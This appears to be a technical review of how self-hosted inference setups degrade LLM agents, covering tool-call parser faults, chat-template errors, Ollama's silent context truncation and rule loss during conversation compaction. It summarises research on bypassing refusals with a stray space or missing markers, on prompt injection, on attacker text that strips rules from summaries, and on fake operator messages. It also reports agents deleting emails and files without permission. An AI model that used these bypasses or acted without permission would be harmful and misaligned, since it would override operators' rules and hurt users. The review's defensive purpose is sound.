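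In July 2026, a user reported a more severe failure with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on vLLM 0.24.0. According to *tool_choice*, a report on the model's Hugging Face page, forcing a tool call could end in an internal server error. With four tools that were more complex and no limit on reply length, the request ran until the user's software timed out. The user thinks this happens because GLM-5.2 normally writes special tokens that the rules built from the tool descriptions don't allow, so the engine either stops the request or can't find an acceptable next token. This is one user's analysis, but it describes the same kind of mismatch as Wang's parser, in which the rules assume one notation and the model writes another.

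The newer Kimi K3 has a similar problem. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Kimi K3*, warns that K3 occasionally writes tool calls in a format that its own parser does not expect, and suggests checking the calls against the tool descriptions.

These faults all cause a missing action, an error or a delay. None of the reports describes an agent taking the wrong action. A missing action can still do harm if the agent's job is to stop a runaway process or send a warning, particularly when its reply implies that it did.

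A fault in the Kimi K2 parser's streaming mode could be more dangerous. In this mode, the engine sends the reply to the framework in pieces while the model is still writing, so the parser has to work out the arguments from incomplete text. In March 2026, a vLLM contributor proposed a rewrite that raises the parser's buffer from 8 KB to 512 KB, stops markers from leaking between the model's reasoning and its tool calls, and rebuilds the arguments more accurately from the full text so far. An agent that writes a long file in one call can easily exceed 8 KB. The proposal reports no harmful calls, but a parser that assembles arguments incorrectly could pass a tool a shortened file path or half of a file's contents, and the framework would run the call if the result still fitted the tool's description.

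## Wrong chat templates and the loss of refusals

The missing turn marker that broke Kimi K2's tool calls was a chat template fault. Such faults can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse using conversations in one exact text format. An operator can accidentally depart from that format, for example by applying another model's template, leaving out the markers, adding a stray character or losing the system message. Even with the published weights unchanged, the model may then answer requests it refused in the developer's tests.

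Researchers first measured this in 2024, mostly on models of about 7 billion weights. They usually described the changes as attacks, but the same changes can happen by mistake, and one study began that way.

### Where the decision to refuse forms

A language model reads from left to right, so its internal state at each token can't draw on later text. Of the chat template's markers, only those after the user's message, which end the user's turn and open the model's reply, can therefore carry information about the request. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls these later markers the template region and tests whether six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families use it to recognise harm.

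The researchers first compared the models' attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction, on harmful requests and harmless ones of the same length. On harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request to the template region. For example, one part of Llama 3 8B focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but on the word "assistant" in the template markers when the request was harmful.

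To check that the models relied on the template region, Leong and colleagues replaced some of the internal values for a harmful request with values from a harmless one. Replacing them in only a few attention heads in the template region pushed the models strongly towards complying. Replacing them in the request itself had much less effect. When the replacement continued during the replies, the models complied about as often as under established jailbreak methods, and sometimes more often.

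A format error could therefore weaken refusals, since evidence of harm collects at particular markers in these models. But Leong and colleagues kept the correct template throughout, so their results don't show how large this effect would be. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found similar signals at the markers that open the reply in more recent families, including DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### A stray space

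In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found the effect by accident. In another experiment, a stray space followed the template for Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2, and the model began to answer harmful requests. They then tested eight open models on 100 such requests, with and without the space.

| Model | Harmful answers, correct template (%) | Harmful answers, extra space (%) |
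|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 |
| Guanaco 7B | 36 | 100 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 58 |
| Falcon 7B | 73 | 84 |
| MPT 7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as affected, but the evidence is strong for only four. Falcon already answered most of the requests with the correct template, and MPT's rise of six points could be chance. Vicuna 13B went from 1% to 72%, so the effect was not limited to the smallest models.

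The likely cause is how models split text into tokens. Tokenizers usually join a space to the word that follows, so a space on its own is rare in training text. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. With the extra space, many models began their replies with a number, as if starting a list, and without it none did. A reply that starts as a list of steps is unlikely to become a refusal.

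The stray space probably didn't affect Llama 2 because its replies always begin with a space. Lin and colleagues tested this by training Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary examples whose replies began with a space. This version answered 23% of the harmful requests after a stray space, compared with 99% for a version trained on the same examples without the leading space.

An operator would probably not notice the fault in a quality check. Mistral's score on school maths problems fell only slightly with the space. On some checks, a model might even score higher with the wrong format. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), all six models tested scored higher on 200 maths questions without their chat template than with it.

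### Missing markers and borrowed templates

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *ChatBug* that leaving out all the markers does more damage than using another model's template. They sent 520 harmful requests to four open models in several formats, including OpenAI's ChatML. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text, classified as harmful.

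| Model | Own template (%) | No markers (%) | ChatML (%) | Vicuna's template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | 3.7 (its own) |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

With another model's chat template, Llama 3 refused almost as reliably as with its own, and Mistral refused more reliably. Only Vicuna lost most of its protection. Another model's template still marks who is speaking, which may be enough for most models to keep refusing.

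Vicuna and Mistral already gave some harmful replies with the correct template, and leaving out the markers made those replies more frequent. Llama 3's failure looks new because it gave no harmful replies to 520 requests with the correct template, although its true rate could still be about 0.6%. A developer who tested Llama 3 only in the correct format would have no reason to expect harmful replies to half of the requests when the markers are missing.

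Training can reduce this dependence. After 20 passes of training on wrongly formatted examples, Vicuna gave no harmful replies when the markers were missing, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 6.02. After five passes, it gave harmful replies to 2.6% of requests without markers and 33.3% of requests in ChatML. Jiang and colleagues also tried a system message reminding the model to be responsible, which cut the rate of harmful replies from 40.4% to 16.3% without markers and from 37.9% to 2.7% in ChatML.

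### Dropped and merged system messages

Templates can also drop the system message. If a template has no rule for the system role, it may raise an error, which the operator will see, or omit the message, which the operator probably won't notice. The agent framework's logs would still show the message because the framework did send it, so the operator could find the omission only by checking the final text that the engine passes to the model.

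Other templates merge the system message with the user's. Google's template for Gemma 3, for example, puts the system message at the start of the user's first message because the model has no separate system role. The model still reads the operator's rules, but only their position and wording separate them from the user's text.

A lost system message matters most when the developer's safety tests depended on it. For all the evaluations in the Llama 2 technical report, Meta used a safety prompt, a system message telling the model to be safe and honest. An operator whose template drops that prompt is running a configuration that Meta did not evaluate in the report.

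*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on 400 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on school maths problems. GPT-4 rated the replies for harm, and only those with the highest score counted. The fine-tuned rows are averages of three training runs.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Served with markers and safety prompt (%) | Served with markers only (%) | Served with neither (%) |
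|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 2.75 | 11.75 |
| Fine-tuned with markers only | 1.08 | 11.00 | 34.08 |
| Fine-tuned with neither | 0.42 | 7.83 | 40.08 |

Fine-tuning on harmless maths made the model less safe in every format, often most of all when it was served in the format used for training. A version fine-tuned and served with the safety prompt gave harmful answers to 18.08% of requests. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend training without the safety prompt and adding it when serving the model. This kept most of the gain in maths, with a score of 30.0% compared with 33.4% when the training and serving formats matched.

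However, the method makes much of the model's protection depend on one system message. If a user's chat template drops that message, the rate of harmful answers rises from 1.08% to 11.00%.

The two studies got different results for the original Llama 2 without the markers. On the same 520 requests, Lyu and colleagues found one harmful answer (0.19%), while Jiang and colleagues found 12.7%. Jiang and colleagues sent each request alone, while Lyu and colleagues used a minimal plain-text template and a judge that was stricter about what counted as harmful. The size of the effect depends on both the template and the judge.

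### Templates used in later training

Many self-hosted models are small models trained to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models on harmless instructions, either in the chat template or as plain text. They then tested every model in its normal chat template.

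Training in the chat template usually reduced refusals more than training in plain text. Gemma 2 2B originally complied with 16.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful prompts. After distillation, it complied with 51.4% when trained in the chat template and 19.2% when trained in plain text. This fits Lyu and colleagues' result that harmless training examples weaken refusals most for prompts in the same format as the examples.

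Budathoki and colleagues found large losses of refusals when both models used the chat template, but little change when only one did. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the small model's template, not the larger model's, mainly drives the loss. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B complied more often when neither model had used the chat template (29.8%) than when only the small model had (13.4%), which their explanation doesn't predict.

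How well lost refusals can be restored also depends on the prompt format. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested repairs on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. With one method, the harmful-answer rate was 3.1% when the repair used the same template as the fine-tuning, but 46.3% when it used raw text. An operator who downloads a model described as repaired would need to know which template its maker used.

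### Tests on newer models

Budathoki and colleagues also tested the original small models with and without their chat templates. The models date from 2024 but are newer than most in the earlier studies. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests.

| Model | SORRY-Bench, chat template (%) | SORRY-Bench, plain text (%) | HarmBench, chat template (%) | HarmBench, plain text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
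| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 35.2 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 | 44.9 | 17.7 | 33.9 |

All three models complied more often without the template, though the increase was smaller than for Vicuna or Llama 3 8B in Jiang and colleagues' study. A partly wrong template can lead to more compliance than no template. When Budathoki and colleagues removed only the markers that name the speaker, Qwen2.5 3B complied with 48.8% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 32.1% when they sent the request alone.

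A missing template is one possible cause of the large refusal losses in Kadadekar's audit of quantized models. The audit's AWQ and GPTQ files of Llama 3.2 3B lost 21 to 23 points of refusals, close to the model's 23-point rise on HarmBench above. The prompts and measures differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Kadadekar's Qwen2.5 7B files apparently passed the audit, although Qwen2.5 3B also lost refusals without its template.

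*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the chat template made Llama 3.1 8B harder to jailbreak but Qwen3 4B easier. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which includes tests on Qwen3 1.7B, reports that safety-trained models remained sensitive to formatting changes even when they refused reliably in the usual format.

No published study appears to have measured how a wrong template affects refusals in the larger open models of 2026, such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6. One team tried with Gemma 4 31B but could not get a usable result.

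### Gemma 4 31B without its template

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ASCII Attack*, noticed that, of their eleven models, only Gemma 4 31B lacked a working chat template in its Ollama file. The file held a stub that returned the prompt unchanged, and Ollama itself supplied the real template. The researchers sent the model the same 640 prompts with the template applied and with it bypassed. Half the prompts were direct harmful questions, and half were harmful requests presented as art.

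Without the template, the model mostly failed to write sensible text. Among the art prompts, 76.9% of replies were degenerate, almost all repeating the same words in a loop, compared with 0.3% with the template. Llama Guard 3 judged 19.7% of the replies to these prompts harmful without the template and 1.6% with it, but most of the replies it flagged without the template were loops. Matching refusal phrases was a worse measure, showing a template effect of 52.5 points because loops contain no refusal phrases.

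Gu, Dong and colleagues concluded that the test could not show how the template affects refusals. Their result also casts some doubt on the older figures. For Vicuna without markers, Jiang and colleagues classed 90.6% of replies as harmful by matching phrases and 40.4% with Llama Guard 2, and even the lower figure may include some nonsense replies. Lin and colleagues' figures are more reliable because they read 80 of the replies and agreed with the automatic verdict on 74.

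For an operator, the loops are better than a silent loss of refusals, because anyone who tries the model will see that something is wrong. Smaller faults may be less obvious.

When the engine supplies the template, updating the engine could change the model's behaviour even if the model file stays the same. Gu, Dong and colleagues found identical templates in the two versions of Ollama they had used, 0.24.0 and 0.30.8, so this risk did not affect their results. They still recommend that researchers record the engine's version as well as the model's name.

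Templates in model files can also be missing or wrong. Only five of Lin and colleagues' eight models came with a template in their Hugging Face files. Kimi K2's developer corrected its published template, but the tests before and after the correction covered tool calls, not refusals.

### From chat refusals to agents

These studies scored replies to harmful requests and didn't give the models tools. They show that a format error can make a model write harmful text, but not whether it makes an agent take harmful actions.

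An agent also relies on its chat template to call tools. Without one, the model would not see the tool descriptions in the format it learned, so the agent would probably stop working and the operator would notice. A stray space or a dropped system message is more dangerous because the agent may still call tools correctly, so the operator is less likely to notice the error.

If the template drops the log-file agent's system message, the agent loses the rule "ask before deleting" and may delete files without asking, even if its refusal training is intact. Lyu and colleagues found that a system message can strongly affect a model's behaviour, but they measured refusals of harmful requests, not obedience to an operator's rules.

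Leong and colleagues' explanation may also apply differently to agents. The models they studied read a single request followed directly by the markers that open the reply. An agent often reads a long tool result between the user's request and its next action, and the harmful part may be in that result. The model would then have to detect harm at the markers based on text that the user did not write.

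A chat template that has no role for tool results may write them as user messages. An instruction an attacker planted in a file would then reach the model in the same format as a user's request. Jiang and colleagues mention that chat templates can help models resist prompt injection, and a template that merges these roles would remove some of that help.

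## Short context windows that drop an agent's instructions

An agent with a correct chat template can still lose its instructions if the conversation doesn't fit in the context window. Ollama users are especially exposed to this because Ollama's default window is often too small for an agent.

### Ollama's default window

As of May 2026, Ollama's *Context length* page lists three defaults that depend on video memory: about 4,000 tokens for machines with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for those with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 for those with more. The same page recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, coding tools and web search. An operator who keeps the lowest default therefore runs an agent with about a sixteenth of the recommended minimum.

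Ollama's default context window was 2,048 tokens until version 0.6.7 raised it to 4,096, according to tidely's *ollama*, a change to another program that connects to Ollama. That program kept assuming 2,048 for more than a month after the release. Ollama introduced the memory-based defaults around the start of February 2026.

Many pages still give Ollama's old default context lengths. In May 2026, Ollama's own *FAQ* still listed 4,096 tokens, and in July a copy on another site still gave 2,048. It is riskier to assume that the new default applies to an older installation. Someone with a 24 GiB card might read that the default is 32,000 tokens while running a version that uses 4,096.

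Setting a larger context window in a program that uses Ollama doesn't always change the window Ollama runs with. In October 2025, joelam33-coder reported in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size* that instructions were being lost in RAGFlow, a program for asking questions about documents. The user had set 8,192 tokens in RAGFlow, but Ollama still ran the model with 4,096. A reply on behalf of the RAGFlow team said that RAGFlow doesn't reliably pass the setting to Ollama, and that the operator has to set the window in Ollama.

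### What Ollama cuts

The source code of Ollama 0.5.13 shows three different cuts:

- **Message cut.** Before applying the chat template, Ollama drops the oldest messages until the rest fits. It is supposed to keep the system messages, the tool descriptions and the latest message.
- **Prompt cut.** If the finished text is still too long, Ollama keeps the first few tokens and deletes whatever follows them until the text fits. Log lines posted by users show that it keeps four or five tokens, too few to hold an instruction.
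- **Mid-reply cut.** The window also has to hold the reply. If it fills up while the model is writing, Ollama deletes about half of it, again starting right after the first few tokens, and the model carries on.

None of these cuts returns an error to the program that made the request. The prompt cut produces a warning in the server's log, but the other two produce only debug messages, which are off by default.

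Users have therefore tended to discover the problem from strange answers. In *Odd response dependent on file size*, a November 2024 Hugging Face discussion, a user thought a model was ignoring an instruction. The log showed a 2,390-token prompt and a 2,048-token limit, and the user concluded that the model had never received the instruction. Ollama had deleted only 14% of the prompt. In *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*, giocomai posted a log line in which Ollama had cut a prompt from 8,923 tokens to 2,048, a loss of 77%.

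In version 0.5.13, Ollama's replies include the length of the prompt after cutting. If that number equals the window size, or stops growing as the conversation gets longer, some of the text is probably missing.

Later versions of Ollama give programs more control. According to pkg.go.dev, which documents software written in Go, a request can now specify whether to cut old messages, and whether to delete earlier text or return an error when the window fills up. By default, Ollama still seems to cut messages silently. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of an online course, says the cut was still logged only at debug level in June 2026, with a fix proposed. Ollama's *Commit graph* (2026) shows that a developer added a warning on 27 March for people who start agents on local models with less than 64,000 tokens of context, and that another developer removed it the next day.

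Returning an error is a workable alternative. llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* makes that engine reject an overlong prompt with a standard error code. According to the change's description, all other engines do this, but Ollama does not.

### A 9,500-token conversation in a 4,096-token window

Suppose the log-file agent's 1,500-token system prompt includes the rule "ask before deleting". Its tool descriptions take 2,000 tokens, and its history takes 6,000 (24 messages of 250 tokens each). The template writes the system prompt first, then the tool descriptions, then the history. The table shows what remains in a 4,096-token window under Ollama 0.5.13, ignoring the template's markers and assuming that Ollama always keeps the first four tokens.

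| Situation | System prompt left | Tool descriptions left | History left | Is the rule still there? | Warning in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message cut only | 1,500 | 2,000 | 500 | Yes | No |
| Message cut, then a reply longer than 96 tokens | 4 | 1,450 | 500 | No | No |
| Another program sends everything as one block of text | 4 | 0 | 4,092 | No | Yes |
| The latest message is a 3,000-token folder listing | 4 | 1,092 | 3,000 | No | Yes |

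In the first row, the agent keeps its rule but only two messages of history. If those messages are a call to list the folder and its result, the user's request to delete the old log files has been dropped. Ollama keeps the latest message, but in an agent's loop that is often a tool result rather than the user's request.

The second row starts from the same prompt, which takes up 4,000 tokens and leaves 96 for the reply. A model that reasons before acting can easily write more than that. When the context fills up, Ollama keeps the first four tokens and deletes the next 2,046, which removes the system prompt and 550 tokens of tool descriptions. If the model has not yet written its tool call, it writes the call without the rule in its context. The rule may still have some influence, because the cached values for later tokens were computed while it was present.

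This fault is hard to find afterwards because the framework resends the whole conversation with the next request, which puts the rule back in the prompt. An operator who inspects that prompt would find nothing wrong.

In the last row, the message cut drops everything in the history except the listing, but the text is still 6,500 tokens long. The prompt cut then removes the first 2,404 tokens after the four it keeps. The window is now full, so the mid-reply cut happens as soon as the model has written one token. From then on, the model has only the last 2,046 tokens of the folder listing, without the rule, the tools or the request.

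Ollama 0.5.13 can also drop the system message on the first turn. When it checks whether a message fits, it adds the system messages that came before that message. If the conversation has only a system message and one user message, nothing comes before the system message, so Ollama has nothing to add. If the two messages don't fit together, it drops the system message and keeps only the user's. For example, if the user's first message includes 700 tokens of log output, the total is 4,200 tokens, which is too many to fit. Ollama then sends the tool descriptions and the user's message, leaving the agent with a delete tool and no rule about using it. Because these fit easily, Ollama logs no warning. Later versions may have fixed this.

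A larger window delays this. At 250 tokens per message, the agent has room for 2 messages in a 4,096-token window, 117 in a 32,768-token window and 1,034 in the 262,144 tokens that Gemma 4 31B supports. A developer who tests with the full window may never reach the point where text has to be dropped.

### OpenClaw's advice on local models

In May 2026, OpenClaw warned that "small or aggressively quantized cards truncate context and leak safety". This combines two risks. A card with little memory forces a short context window whatever the model's precision. OpenClaw also warned that heavily quantized models are easier to attack through prompt injection, but this still lacks a direct test.

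At that time, OpenClaw recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studios or an equivalent machine with graphics cards, costing about $30,000 or more. It considered a single 24 GB card suitable only for lighter prompts, with slower replies. It also advised operators to run the largest version of a model they could.

By October 2026, OpenClaw's *Local models* had replaced the price with an installer that checks the machine's memory and disk space and recommends a model. Its ready-made configurations all use a 64K window, and the smallest needs 8 GiB of memory. Ollama would give the same small machine a 4K window by default. OpenClaw cautions that meeting the memory requirement doesn't guarantee that the model will fit or run fast enough.

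The installer also requires the model to complete a real tool call before making it the default. This would catch a missing parser, and probably a template fault as severe as the one that affected Kimi K2 on vLLM, but not a fault that appears only in a long conversation. OpenClaw notes that a model that answers a short prompt may still fail an agent's turn, and recommends testing it on real tasks.

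OpenClaw now shortens the prompt for local models too. On Ollama and LM Studio, it leaves out most tool descriptions by default and lets the model search for tools as needed. If this cut the log-file agent's tool descriptions from 2,000 tokens to 500, the room for history in a 4,096-token window would grow from 596 tokens to 2,096. The model would need extra steps to find its tools, and a small model may do this less well.

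Both versions of the guide describe a check that warns about small windows and blocks very small ones, with lowest limits of 8K for the warning and 4K for the block. However, the check depends on the window size that OpenClaw detects or the operator enters. The guide's sample settings list 196,608 tokens for a local model. If an operator copies that number but the server runs with 4,096, OpenClaw would probably calculate that it has plenty of room and not compact the conversation, while the server deletes text on almost every turn.

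In its instructions for running OpenClaw, NVIDIA asks operators to match the two numbers. It sets a minimum of 32K tokens and recommends 64K or more. Its command for Ollama sets the window to 65,536. NVIDIA, OpenClaw and Ollama give no measurements to support 64K, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.

### Rules lost when a framework summarises the conversation

A framework with the correct window size can compact the conversation before the engine cuts anything, usually by having a language model summarize the older messages. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive this step.

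Each test conversation began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a series of harmless tasks and then a request that would break the rule. The agent had to respond with one tool call, and a program checked whether the call broke the rule, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Seven models each ran nine tasks under seven conditions, three times per condition, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent broke the rule.

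| Model | No rule given (%) | Rule visible (%) | After compaction (%) | After compaction, rule pinned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

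To find out why, Chen had another language model check whether each summary still contained the rule. Across five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing. In some of these episodes, an attacker had tried to remove the rule, but a separate check on 81 episodes without an attack gave nearly the same result, 0% and 40%.

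An experiment with GLM-5.1 gives stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. The model never broke the rule in an uncompressed conversation of about 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when given the same summary plus the rule.

Chen suggests that losing a rule to compaction can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction (59%) than when it was given no rule (37%). With 27 episodes in each condition, that difference could be chance. Across all seven models, there were fewer violations overall after compaction than with no rule.

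The 30% figure also depends on the tight limit Chen deliberately set on summary length. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. An operator who allows longer summaries can expect a violation rate far below 30%, but a small window makes longer summaries difficult. In the 4,096-token example, the system prompt and tool descriptions leave a total of 596 tokens for the summary, the recent messages and the reply.

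Violations rose most, by an average of 50 points, for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a required language. They rose by only 6 points for prohibitions on actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. An "ask before deleting" rule is closer to the first group when the files are old logs, because deleting them is an ordinary request.

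The model that writes the summary matters more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Self-hosted agents may use the same local model for both jobs. An operator could have a better model write the summaries, but sending the conversation to a hosted model would give up some of the privacy that leads people to self-host.

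### System messages are safer only if the engine keeps them

Where the rule appears also matters. In a test with three models and five of the organisation-specific rules, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, because the framework kept that message unchanged. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 points when it was in the agent's stored memory, and 33 points when it was in a tool's output.

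Chen therefore treats the system message as a separate, safer place for rules. Ollama's message cut also keeps the system message, but its prompt cut and mid-reply cut delete the start of the text, where the system message usually is. So a rule can survive the framework's compaction and then be deleted by the engine. Chen's agents ran through hosted services, so the study couldn't have detected this.

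Dropping old messages without a summary led to the most violations of the four methods Chen compared. Violations occurred in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for an ordinary summary and 36% for summaries built up in stages. A method that kept the oldest turn as well as the newest ones led to none, because the rule was in the oldest turn. Ollama's message cut is the worst of these methods for any rule a user gave in conversation, since it protects only system messages and the latest message.

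Chen found similar problems in common frameworks. With LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of episodes and GLM-5.1 in 70%, with 20 episodes each. With a setting in Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke it in all 20 episodes.

### An inbox emptied without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summary instructions.

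In each of 100 sessions, the user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the framework compacted the conversation into a summary, and the user sent a short message such as "continue". The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the user's instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it. The sessions combine 20 random starting points with five versions of the final message, so they are not 100 fully independent trials.

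Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one example that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Repeating the rule is not enough in such a case, because the agent receives both an order to delete and a rule against it.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 rules in long conversations from three sources: ordinary chats, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the rules. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of conversation. Two other methods did not use a chat model to write a summary. One kept the last five turns and the other deleted less important words, and both lost essentially all of the rules placed at the start.

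Most of these conversations are artificial, since Wang and colleagues joined shorter ones and inserted the rules. They also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. The agent sometimes repeated a rule while it worked, which made the rule more likely to survive.

Users can make an agent a little more likely to keep a rule by wording it more emphatically. With one set of summary instructions, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of the rules when users stated them plainly and 24.1% when users called them important and said they applied to the whole session.

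### More frequent compaction in a small window

Compaction affects hosted agents too, and three of the seven models in Chen's study are proprietary, so developers could find this failure by testing their own services in long enough conversations. A small context window makes the failure worse because compaction starts sooner and happens more often.

Wang and colleagues found that summaries of shorter conversations kept more rules. In the tool-use conversations, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew. A single compaction may therefore drop fewer rules in a small window than in a large one.

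A smaller window needs more compactions, which reduces this advantage. An agent that processes 100,000 tokens in a 10,000-token window needs about ten. If each one independently had a 90% chance of keeping the rule, the rule would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. In the same kind of conversation, gpt-oss-120b with its better summary instructions kept 36.3% of rules after one compaction at 100,000 tokens. On these rough numbers, the small window is no better by the end, and the agent may have worked without its rule for much of the task. Real compactions aren't independent, since a rule that reaches the first summary may be easier to keep in the next. But Chen found that violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

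A small window also makes it easier for an attacker to remove a rule. Chen tested documents that contained either a lot of harmless text or an instruction to leave the rule out of the summary. Neither raised the average rate of rule-breaking across the seven models above the 30% seen with ordinary compaction, but instructions tailored to each model were much more effective. They led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to break the rules in 65% of episodes, although it had resisted the standard instruction every time. In a 4,096-token window, an attacker may not need an instruction, because a long enough file could push the rule out of the text, as the folder listing did in the example above.

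OpenClaw recommends leaving compaction on to limit the damage from prompt injection, since a summary may leave out an attacker's text. But Chen's results show that the summary may leave out the operator's rule instead.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's solution is to pin the rule, which means the framework stores it separately and adds it back word for word after each compaction. Pinning cut violations to 0% for all seven models, as the table above shows, and also prevented them under the standard attacks. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, around 1% of a 4,096-token window. In a separate test, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted requests, so pinning didn't make them refuse everything.

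On a small local setup, the position of the pinned rule also matters. If the framework puts it back at the start of the prompt, Ollama could still remove it when shortening the prompt or making room mid-reply. Adding the rule to the latest message should be safer, because Ollama deletes older text first. Neither study tested this.

Pinning requires someone to decide which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues automated this with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that reads each user message and adds any rule it finds to a list, which the framework attaches to the summary. This kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the rules in the three types of conversation. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93.4% and 96.3%. The model reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a file or a tool's output. It would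 also need memory on a machine that may already be short of it.

Agents sometimes break a pinned rule when a recent message falsely claims to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules. They did so in 17% of Chen's episodes with such a message. Labelling the rule as one that no message could override reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules outside the text the model reads. Requiring approval before each deletion avoids the problem for the log-file agent.

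## The same weights on different inference engines

The same 16-bit weights can give different answers in vLLM and Ollama, even with the same chat template and context window, because each engine has its own code for the network's calculations and its own defaults for choosing tokens. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that switching only the engine changed one model's score on a maths benchmark by up to 16.6 points. Most of that gap came from Ollama defaults that an operator can correct.

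### Matching everything except the engine

Pape and colleagues, at the German research centre CISPA, tested vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and LMDeploy, using Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion weights on school maths problems (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), short factual questions and programming tasks.

The researchers designed the comparison to exclude the faults described in earlier sections. Every engine loaded 16-bit weights, so rounding to 8 or 4 bits couldn't explain a difference. A script outside the engines applied the chat template and sent each engine the same finished text, which should rule out template errors. The researchers also fixed the context window, always took the highest-scoring token, and sent requests one at a time to the same type of graphics card. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems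 that four of the models solved.

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (%) | Qwen3 4B (%) | Qwen3 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 84.2 | 78.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| vLLM | 83.9 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| SGLang | 84.2 | 78.2 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| llama.cpp | 84.2 | 78.2 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| LMDeploy | 84.5 | 73.5 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Ollama | 74.3 | 61.9 | 90.8 | 91.8 |

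Most engines' scores agree to within a point. Ollama scored about ten points below the reference for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6 points below it for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. On GPQA, the gap between the best and worst engine was 3 to 9 points for every model. But GPQA has only 198 questions, so even the largest gap amounts to 17 questions.

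Scores also don't reflect every changed answer. With Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer from the reference on 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems (27.4%), but it solved 219 fewer problems. The other 142 changes cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

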